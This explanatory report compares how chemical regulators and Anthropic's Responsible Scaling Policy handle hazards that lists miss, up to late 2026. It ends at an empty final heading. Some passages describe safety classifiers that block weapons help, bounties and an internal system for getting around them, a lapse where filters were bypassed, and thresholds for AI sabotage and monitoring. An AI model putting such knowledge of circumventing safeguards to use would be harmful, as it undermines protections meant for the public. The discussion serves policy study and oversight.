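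Once the rules take effect, researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers that comply. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the rules don't cover other buyers and calls on Congress to close the gap.

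## Chemical safety: three ways to deal with substances not on a list

Chemical regulators find it even harder than biosafety officials to list every danger, because companies keep inventing new substances and two chemicals that are fairly safe apart can be deadly together. Three bodies of law handle this differently. The US rule for preventing accidents at chemical plants applies mainly to a fixed list of substances. The treaty against chemical weapons also has lists, but it bans any toxic chemical, listed or not, that someone intends to use as a weapon. US and European laws on commercial chemicals require companies to notify regulators of new substances or to supply test data on them.

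### A closed list: the US rule for chemical plants

In December 1984 a toxic gas leak in Bhopal, India, quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. After Bhopal and several other disasters, the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. Plants covered by the standard must run a safety programme with 14 elements, including collecting data on their chemicals, analysing what could go wrong, training workers and reviewing the hazards of any change to the process.

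According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, these duties apply to employers who have a threshold quantity of a listed chemical or flammable material, or who make explosives or fireworks. The list has 137 entries, including 38 chemicals listed because they are highly reactive, meaning roughly that they can explode or break down violently. OSHA took those 38 from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association table that rated chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability, keeping the ones rated 3 or 4.

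The association had designed its ratings for emergency crews, who need to know quickly what they are facing. A rating describes how unstable a chemical is on its own. It does not account for reactions with substances other than water, or for the temperatures and pressures inside a particular process. The table covered 325 chemicals, while more than 200,000 appear in national and international regulations.

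The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program of 1996, which protects people living near plants. Congress had told EPA to consider reactivity when it drew up its list. EPA decided it lacked the technical information to define a reactive substance, so it listed chemicals only for toxicity or flammability.

### The 2002 study of reactive accidents

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules. After a runaway reaction injured nine people at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, in 1998, CSB studied such accidents as a group and published *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002).

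Investigators searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals, insurers' publications and news reports. They looked for US accidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which an uncontrolled chemical reaction had caused serious harm, such as deaths, injuries, major property damage or an evacuation. They left out accidents in transport, laboratories, mining, explosives factories and military sites. They found 167 accidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

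CSB then checked whether the chemicals involved were covered by the two rules, including for accidents that had happened before the rules existed.

| Were the chemicals covered? | OSHA's rule | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% |
| No | 50% | 60% |
| Could not be determined | 20% | 20% |

According to CSB's summary, over 50% of the accidents involved chemicals outside the existing rules. But in over 90% of the accidents, literature available to the industry already documented the hazard. These shares add up to more than 140%, so at least 40% of the accidents, or about 67, involved both a chemical outside the rules and a documented hazard.

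The evidence on causes supports this, though CSB had it for only 37 accidents. Just one of those involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. In more than 60% of the 37, the company had not properly identified or evaluated its hazards. So most of these hazards were unlisted but known to somebody, though not to the people who wrote the list or, often, to the people who ran the plant.

CSB's survey of companies helps explain why. Five of the nine that answered considered computer tools for predicting dangerous reactions "not valuable". One company the investigators visited had more than 60,000 reactivity test results in its own database. Companies generally didn't share such data because they worried about liability and trade secrets, and thought outsiders would need an expert to interpret the data.

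These figures need some care because CSB described its 167 accidents as only a sample and drew no conclusions about rates or trends. OSHA's database contained 70% of them, but OSHA had not recorded any as reactive accidents, so there was no easy way to find the ones that CSB missed. The 90% figure also relies on hindsight, since an investigator knows which reaction to look up after an explosion, while an engineer would have had to think of it beforehand among many others.

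### Why a longer list would not have been enough

In April 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. They had been blending aluminium powder with another solid when water got into the blender, probably because of a mechanical failure. The fire protection association rated the two ingredients 1 and 2, so neither was on OSHA's list. The company that had hired Napp rated the finished mixture 3, which would have been high enough for the list if OSHA had listed mixtures.

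Six labour unions asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2. CSB later calculated that even adding every chemical rated 1 to 4 would cover fewer than half of the chemicals in its 167 accidents. Most of the rest were rated 0 or had no rating. At a leather company in Michigan in 1999, a supervisor mistook a delivery for a different chemical and directed the driver to the wrong tank. The delivery mixed with the tank's contents and produced a toxic gas that killed the driver. Neither substance had a rating, and the danger came from mixing them.

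The CSB therefore called lists of chemicals "an inadequate approach" to reactive hazards. A list classifies substances as dangerous in themselves, but much of the danger depends on the process. Tests of single AI models have a similar weakness.

Listing a chemical doesn't guarantee safety either. In February 1999 an explosion in Pennsylvania killed five people at Concept Sciences and next door, while the company was making its first full-scale batch of hydroxylamine. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list, and the company knew it could explode but had not adequately evaluated the danger.

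CSB considered several replacements for the list. Regulators could cover any substance or mixture that releases more than a set amount of heat when it reacts. They could require an expert analysis of each process and regulate those that could cause a catastrophe. Or they could require a safety case, in which the operator explains in detail why the process is safe and the regulator examines the explanation. These approaches would cover more hazards, but the last two in particular need experts at the plant and in the agency. Two trade associations had already told OSHA in 1996 that wider coverage would cost a great deal, bring little benefit and burden small businesses heavily.

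### What has changed since 2002

The federal lists have changed very little. John Henshaw, then head of OSHA, indicated that the agency would rely on guidance and its "general duty clause" instead of amending the standard, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, so the law has always covered some hazards outside the closed list.

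But the clause is hard to use for reactive hazards. OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Industry standards are a common form of proof, but in 2002 there was none for managing reactive hazards. The clause also doesn't cover a hazard that nobody has recognised. It suits the situation CSB described, in which knowledge of the hazard exists somewhere, but mostly it lets OSHA punish a company after an accident.

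OSHA asked for public comments on modernising the standard in 2013, consulted small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022. In September 2025 it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reports that the project was still on that list in the 2026 agenda, published on 3 July. According to the law firm Orr & Reno, OSHA does not expect to take any new regulatory step on projects on the list within 12 months.

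OSHA did meet another CSB request, to record reactive accidents so that they could be tracked, and CSB closed that request as acceptably met (*Status Change Summary*, 2021). New Jersey went further than the federal government in 2003 by extending its own accident-prevention rules to reactive hazards, including mixtures.

EPA, meanwhile, is moving towards lighter regulation. A February 2026 proposal would change several requirements due to begin in May 2027 and bring EPA's programme back into line with OSHA's standard (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, 2026, *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again*).

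On 8 December 2020 a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in West Virginia, killing one worker. Debris landed almost half a mile away, and people within two miles had to stay indoors for more than four hours. Neither federal rule covered the chemical in the dryer, and the consultancy Primatech reports that CSB thought this gap had contributed to the explosion. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) shows that the board sent OSHA nearly the same recommendation as in 2002. The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal 2020 explosion at Optima Belle* notes that neither agency had by then acted on the original request to expand its rules.

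### A list with a catch-all clause: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or research into protection against toxic chemicals, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. Diplomats call this the "general purpose criterion".

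Chlorine shows why the treaty needs to cover substances that are not on its lists. Water companies use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, so banning it would be absurd, and the lists do not include it. But a government that drops a cylinder of chlorine on a town has still used a chemical weapon.

The lists, called schedules, have a different job. They tell governments and inspectors which legitimate activities to watch.

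| Schedule | Chemicals | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and key ingredients with little or no other use, such as sarin | Very small permitted quantities, declaration of facilities, strict inspection, limits on transfers |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals and ingredients with modest commercial use | Declaration and inspection above set quantities |
| 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene | Declaration and inspection above higher quantities |

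The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, can also inspect some large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, and states must declare every chemical weapon they possess, scheduled or not. But a laboratory that makes a few grams of an unscheduled poison, supposedly for research, has no routine duty to declare it. Most routine monitoring therefore covers only scheduled chemicals, although the ban applies to unscheduled ones too.

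### Novichok: illegal in 2018, listed in 2020

On 4 March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. None of the known weapons on Schedule 1 was quite like it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. A second incident with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury that June, caused a death.

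The general purpose criterion made the attack illegal from the start. Britain could accuse Russia of breaking the treaty without waiting for an amendment, and an OPCW team could collect samples and confirm the chemical's identity within weeks. If the treaty had banned only the chemicals on its schedules, a new nerve agent would have been lawful until diplomats added it.

Adding Novichok agents to the treaty's list took more than two years. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the process. The US, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed an addition in October 2018, and OPCW's Executive Council approved it the following January. Russia objected and proposed its own list, which the council rejected because one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia later dropped that part, and the member states adopted both proposals on 27 November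 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), which Costanzi Research explains was 180 days after OPCW notified the member states. Chemistry World described the new entries as the first chemicals added since the treaty came into force.

Like most of the hazards in CSB's study, Novichoks were unlisted, but people had heard of them. A Russian scientist published a book that discussed them in 2008, and OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011. The advisers found no information they could verify, and the published chemical structures contradicted one another. A schedule has to specify exactly which molecules it covers, so unverified reports were not enough to amend it. The general purpose criterion doesn't depend on knowing the molecule in advance, so it could apply once there was evidence.

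Listing did bring practical benefits. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* says Schedule 1 chemicals face the treaty's strictest restrictions and declaration requirements. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out what governments had to declare about the new entries and what OPCW would inspect. OPCW also added verified data on some of the chemicals to the reference database that its laboratories use to identify samples.

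The new entries were broad. The joint proposal defined two families of molecules by their general structure, and Kelle reports an estimate of about 300 billion possible members, even without counting some of the variants. Russia complained that some of these molecules might not be very toxic. Academic researchers worried instead that the proposals still covered too few types of agent.

A poisoning soon justified the researchers' concern. On 20 August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. There is no public evidence that the poisoners chose it to avoid the list, and they would have gained nothing legally by doing so. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will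 ever be complete".

A general ban still needs somebody to enforce it. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning, and Russia's reply did not address their questions. They could have requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest investigative tool, but had not when Kelle wrote. Such an inspection might have found little and would certainly have deepened the political split.

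Purpose is also difficult to monitor. Kelle points out that officials who aren't chemists may be unable to tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, let alone what its owner intends. Kelle urged member states to reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

AI regulators have also tried catch-all clauses. The main difficulty with applying this one to AI is that it depends on intent. It works well against poisoners but would be much less useful against an AI system that causes harm neither its developer nor its user intended.

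### A duty to notify: the US Toxic Substances Control Act

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to notify EPA about new chemicals, whether or not they believe the chemicals are dangerous. EPA keeps an inventory of commercial chemicals, and a company must normally give at least 90 days' notice before making or importing a chemical that isn't on it. There are exemptions, including one for small quantities used only in research.

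*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts novel chemicals, pathogens and new pesticides among the closest comparisons for advanced AI, because the harm can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. The paper is concerned with AI models that companies use internally and may never release. The chemical law is stricter about timing than most AI safety frameworks because it requires notice before commercial production, not just before sale.

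The original act was much weaker than this sounds. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce went onto the first inventory, and companies could keep selling them without review. EPA could order tests on one of these only if it showed that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people's exposure was substantial, and the risk was often hard to show without the tests.

EPA did review new chemicals, but companies had to submit only the data they already had, which gave them little reason to run tests beforehand. EPA once estimated that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data. Its scientists usually predicted a new chemical's effects from those of similar molecules, much as a biosafety committee provisionally classifies a new virus by its relatives. If EPA took no action within the review period, the company could go ahead.

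Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. EPA spent a decade preparing a ban on most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of it, partly because EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk.

Congress rewrote the act in 2016. EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production can begin. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must impose restrictions, which can include required testing. Missing data now count against the chemical instead of in its favour. EPA can also order tests more easily, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction.

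The reform also requires EPA to evaluate existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at any time. EPA counts about 42,000 chemicals as active in US commerce. If each evaluation took three years and EPA did no more than 20 at once, evaluating them all would take about 6,300 years. Most will never need a full evaluation, but the calculation shows how long an exemption for existing products can last.

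### A duty to test: the EU's REACH

The EU had a similar exemption until 2007. Companies had to test new chemicals and notify regulators of them, but had no routine duty to do so for the about 100,000 substances on the market by September 1981. This encouraged manufacturers to keep using old chemicals that nobody had properly tested instead of developing new ones that might be safer.

The REACH regulation, which took effect in June 2007, ended the difference between new and existing substances. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties and hazards. The data requirements increase with the tonnage. Existing substances had to meet the same requirements in stages, from the largest volumes in 2010 to the smallest in 2018.

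| | US law of 1976 | US law since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | The company gives notice and can proceed unless EPA acts | The company gives notice and waits for EPA's decision | The company registers the substance, usually from one tonne a year |
| Test data | Whatever the company already has | The same, but EPA can order more | A standard set that grows with tonnage |
| Existing chemicals | No systematic review | EPA evaluates them in order of priority | The same registration duty, phased in by 2018 |

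REACH has produced public data on more than 20,000 substances, and some of it is useful outside Europe. When CSB repeated its recommendation to OSHA after the Optima Belle explosion, it added REACH files to the sources that US plants should consult about reactive hazards. A general duty to produce information can therefore help with the problem CSB found in 2002, which was largely that knowledge wasn't reaching the people who needed it.

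The system relies heavily on what companies submit. Registration does not mean that the agency has approved a substance or checked all the data. At first, the agency had to examine only 5% of the files in each tonnage band for compliance. After reviews found many files deficient, the EU raised the minimum to 20%, to be reached in stages.

REACH covers substances that no list names, but its standard tests are designed to detect particular kinds of harm, such as cancer, damage to fertility or poisoning of aquatic life. They could miss a chemical that does damage in another way. Until 2023, the EU had no formal hazard classes for chemicals that disrupt hormones or for those that persist in the environment and move easily through water. A fixed set of evaluations for every new AI model could likewise miss harms it was not designed to detect.

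### Replacing PFOA with its relatives

PFOA is a fluorinated chemical that DuPont used for decades to make Teflon. It was already in commerce in 1976, so regulators did not review it as a new substance. It barely breaks down in the environment, stays in the human body for years and is linked to cancer and other diseases.

The 1976 act did require companies to tell EPA about evidence of substantial risk. EPA accused DuPont of withholding such evidence, including that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled for $16.5 million in 2005 without admitting liability. Here too, people in the industry knew about a danger long before the regulator did.

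In 2006 DuPont and seven other companies agreed with the EPA to work towards eliminating PFOA by 2015. Manufacturers still needed a substitute, and the easiest candidates were close chemical relatives. DuPont chose a shorter molecule and called the technology GenX. Substitutes like this are often harmful too, because the properties that make a chemical useful can also make it harmful. The strong bonds between carbon and fluorine help these substances withstand heat and harsh chemicals, but also stop them from breaking down in nature.

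The duty to notify worked up to a point. DuPont told EPA about the GenX chemicals in 2008, and EPA noticed that they resembled PFOA. In January 2009, EPA allowed production on condition that DuPont run more toxicity tests and capture or recycle 99% of the releases. A closed list containing only PFOA would not have required any of this.

In 2017, however, people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. It came from an upstream plant that DuPont had transferred to a new company, Chemours. The plant had been releasing GenX into the river for decades as an unwanted by-product of another process. EPA had reviewed the chemical only as a product, and its conditions did not apply to by-products.

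Whether GenX was a safer choice than PFOA, the chemical it replaced, is less clear than critics sometimes suggest. In 2021 EPA put the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The figure for PFOA was then 20, so GenX looked worse, but in 2024 EPA cut the PFOA figure to 0.03, which reversed the comparison. GenX also leaves the body much faster. It may well be an improvement, but it is still a persistent pollutant with effects at very small doses, and companies adopted it before anyone had a good estimate of those doses.

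European regulators dealt with GenX through a catch-all clause in REACH. The regulation names several categories of especially worrying substances and allows the agency to add others that raise an "equivalent level of concern". The agency used this provision for GenX in 2019, four years before the new hazard class for persistent, mobile substances existed. The designation brings extra duties and can lead to tighter controls, but it does not ban a substance.

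Regulators have since tried to define these chemicals more broadly. In 2019 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, agreed to restrict PFOA, its salts and the compounds that can break down into it. That group does not include GenX. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting all PFAS, a class of more than 10,000 fluorinated substances that includes both PFOA and GenX. Manufacturers could then no longer avoid the rule by switching to another PFAS. They object that members of the class differ greatly in how dangerous they are, much as Russia did about the Novichok families. Some PFAS used in computer chips or medical devices also have no ready substitute, so the proposal would give manufacturers extra years to find one for many such uses.

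## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows that a threshold can be hard to use even when the hazard is listed, whereas chemical regulators have trouble mainly with substances missing from their lists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. All of them cover biological weapons, and since October 2024 they have also included a threshold for automating AI research. For both hazards, the company has had models that it could not confidently place above or below the threshold.

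### Numbered levels and an implied pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered scale modeled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no real potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could provide some dangerous information, but little that a search engine could not. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

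Each level had its own security measures and limits on use. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protections in place.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the commitment to pause had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global disaster. The second version widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

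After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own rules, and its policy page lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The policy had also called for a sixfold margin of scale between the tests and real danger, but Anthropic's methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. The company considered the resulting risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

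Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024. In its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company promised a "more flexible and nuanced approach". Previously, models passed or failed tests that Anthropic had specified in advance. Now the company had to make an affirmative case, using all its evidence, that a model was well short of each threshold. Anthropic made this change partly because tests written beforehand may miss emerging risks. It let evaluators follow up odd results, but it also gave the company more room to interpret evidence about its own product.

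Anthropic also downgraded the threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, which had previously called for ASL-3 safeguards. The new version replaced it with a "checkpoint", which a model reached when it could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led to closer testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not by itself require stronger ones.

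### Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%.

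This result was worrying but not decisive, because the groups were small and a good written plan does not show that someone could build a working weapon. No responsible company could run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to see whether amateurs with the model can build one. Anthropic therefore said only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. It applied the safeguards while it continued to study the question. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

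The new measures included classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet.

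US biosafety rules require close relatives of the worst pathogens to be treated as dangerous when the risk is uncertain. This approach works well when the precaution is ready and causes fairly little disruption. Anthropic had spent months preparing its classifiers, and most users never ask about pathogens. The company would have found it much harder to halt its main product on the same evidence.

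In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some traffic had bypassed its biological filters for eleven months without its noticing, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but the lapse shows that a correct decision about a threshold does not guarantee that the safeguards are switched on.

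### A research threshold that was hard to rule out

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research than with those for weapons. In March 2025 it split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, "AI R&D-4", if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

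On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company again took a precaution without first resolving whether the threshold applied, by publishing a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

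Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. Anthropic kept a single research threshold, based on the higher of the two old ones, and dropped its commitment to make an affirmative case at the lower level. A new category for sabotage by AI systems, which Anthropic says already applies to several of its models, serves part of the old threshold's purpose. Even so, it is uncomfortable that a company can remove a threshold just as it becomes hard to tell whether its models have reached it.

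### Version 3.0 and its successors

The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The four thresholds shown here are from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
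| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** a substitute for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can resist state hackers |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
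| **Automated research:** replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests and external review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy.

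Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards by numbered level for future models, though it still calls its existing protections "ASL-3". It says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a convincing argument that a system is safe, which is similar to a safety case. This avoids committing engineers to controls that may turn out to be useless. The weakness of this approach, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers can have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. The company thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge these arguments.

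Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promises. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

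The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers released models and some that the company uses only internally. It must describe the evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This is more useful than a statement that a model passed its tests, because readers can examine the reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR did this in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

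Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that doubling AI progress does not mean doubling researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still lists it as current on a policy page updated on 2 December.

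### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would be a credible alarm that might push governments to act. A Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable and then defended releasing the model would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will weaken their promises without adding transparency.

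If, as the collective action argument holds, only rules for everyone can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for them. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that its efforts fell short. They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could reasonably keep whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

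The company's other reason is that the people running the tests have an incentive to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it brings a halt or very expensive safeguards. Leaving the promise in the policy and using the exception would instead tempt the company to argue that its own model adds little to the danger. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for a company to admit what it will not do than to leave a promise in its policy that it would break. Their view of the new policy was rather negative at first but became more positive.

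Making the consequences milder is only one way to reduce this serious incentive problem. Another is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. US genetic research rules similarly require a laboratory to get NIH's approval before lowering its containment. Anthropic's policy still leaves the decision to the company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. It requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not used its new power to request such a review.

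Anthropic still promises to pause, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The pause would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, treats the model as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, although the company says this is hard to establish with full confidence. The card concludes that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear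 and obvious judgment than with previous models".

The strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the others were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

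Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. Generalists would take the top two places about one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and they could also do so by luck if the specialists still had a modest advantage. No teams worked without AI for comparison, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

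Other tests found that the model was poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors. In chemistry, it made arithmetic mistakes and presented made-up quantities as confidently as sourced ones. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most kinds of world-class experts, but could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances of success.

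That distinction matters because version 3.3, which had taken effect two weeks earlier, changed the threshold. According to The Next Web, the threshold had previously covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about, which is a reasonable argument, since many research tools help experts a little. But the company also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which sounds much like the old definition.

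Anthropic added protections anyway. When new filters detect advanced biological research, an older, weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, at least in Anthropic's own apps. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access. The company's own plan would have required roughly the same protections if the model had crossed the threshold.

The finding had a larger effect on what Anthropic had to admit. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure models at the novel weapons threshold well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The company concedes that a determined, highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. If it had declared the threshold crossed, it would apparently have had to report that it did not meet its own recommendation.

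### Warning levels between the thresholds

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0, it described the area near a threshold as a "zone of ambiguity". Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 all fell into this zone, and Anthropic took precautions with each. The policy in force for Opus 4 required them, because Anthropic had to upgrade its safeguards if it could not show that a model was well short of a threshold. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed the threshold and took the extra precautions voluntarily.

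The definitions of these thresholds make a finding of "not crossed" easier to defend than a finding of "crossed". Evaluators need evidence about every stage to show that a model can stand in for experts all the way to a novel weapon, and they cannot ethically test some of those stages. A single stage where the model fails or the evidence is missing is enough to support "not crossed". This bias can affect the outcome even if everyone involved is honest.

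One proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would be tied to something a developer can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish one stage or how often a human has to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance how to respond at each level. For example, it could commit to stronger filters once generalists using a model match specialists at a difficult design task. The rice exercise would then have triggered a response that outsiders could anticipate and check. Partial evidence would count in favour of caution, and a developer that wanted to do less would have to explain why.

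This is a good idea, but it would still require judgement. The measurements would often come from small, expensive trials like the rice exercise, so chance could push a model over a warning level or keep it below. MCNAIR also noted the dependence on labour-intensive human trials when reviewing the evidence that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace novel-weapons experts. A company could also rewrite a warning level as easily as Anthropic rewrote the threshold. And the levels would track progress along routes to a weapon that experts had already mapped, so a model that found a different route might not trigger any of them.

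Anthropic used something similar in 2024, an autonomy checkpoint that was a warning level and called for more testing. In its current policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements. It has not yet added any.

### The research threshold in late 2026

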